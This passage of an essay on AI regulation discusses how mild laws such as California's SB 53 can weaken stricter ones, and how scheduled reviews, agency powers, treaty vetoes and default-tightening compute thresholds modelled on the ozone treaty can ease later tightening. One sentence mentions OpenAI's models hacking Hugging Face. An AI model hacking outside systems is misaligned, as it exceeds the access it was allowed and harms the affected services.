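A mild law can also lead legislators to weaken a stricter one. After California passed a weaker law than New York's, New York amended its own to match much of California's and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Companies prefer similar rules in every state, so the first law to pass tends to become the model.

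Companies have also asked for voluntary commitments to count in place of legal ones. While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom in a letter to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is some evidence that mild limits replace stricter ones, though OpenAI was asking for consistent rules and did not argue that its own framework made a law unnecessary. Clear cases of a company making that argument are hard to find. OpenAI's later request for a stronger SB 53, after its models hacked Hugging Face, is evidence against replacement.

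The most direct threat to stricter rules is legal. A light federal law that overrode state laws could cancel Illinois's audits, whatever the public thought of them. If the federal law set only a minimum, states could still go further.

### Making the next step easier

A *scheduled review* forces officials to reconsider a limit even when no scandal has put it in the news. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to reconsider the list of prohibited practices every year. Lawmakers extended the list to nudification apps, but the outcry over Grok probably mattered more than the annual review. Reviews work better when officials have the evidence ready, as the ozone panels did.

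*An agency with the power to change a limit* can act on a review without waiting for a new law. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to legislators. An agency with this power can weaken a limit as easily as strengthen it, and companies will lobby the agency. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting the agency tighten the limit on its own but requiring legislative approval to loosen it.

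Countries negotiating an international limit also have to decide who can block changes to it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto over lasting changes to the compute cap, whereas two-thirds of the ozone treaty's members can tighten its limits. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let smaller countries outvote it on a technology it considers vital to its defence, so a veto may be necessary to get both to sign. But it makes later tightening much less likely.

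Legislators can avoid some of these fights by making the stricter rule the default, as the ozone treaty did with its 50 percent cut. For example, a law could set a compute trigger at 10^26 FLOP and divide it by three every year unless the regulator published reasons for keeping it unchanged. The trigger would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Companies would know the schedule in advance, and those that wanted a looser rule would have to argue for it.

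*Early monitoring* matters because tightening a limit sensibly requires knowing what it currently permits. UNEP's *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has articles on reporting data, dealing with non-compliance and controlling trade with countries outside the treaty. Governments therefore had figures to work from when they met in London, and the trade controls gave other countries a reason to join. Legislators setting a compute threshold have no comparable figures, which is why Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models came as a surprise.

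Advocates also have to be candid about how little a first step achieves. This is awkward for a minister who has spent months passing the measure, but the carbon tax experiments suggest that candour helps the stricter policy and does little harm to the mild one. A legislator proposing a 60-day waiting period could cite Gould and Bostock's estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, and name the law that should be passed in that time.
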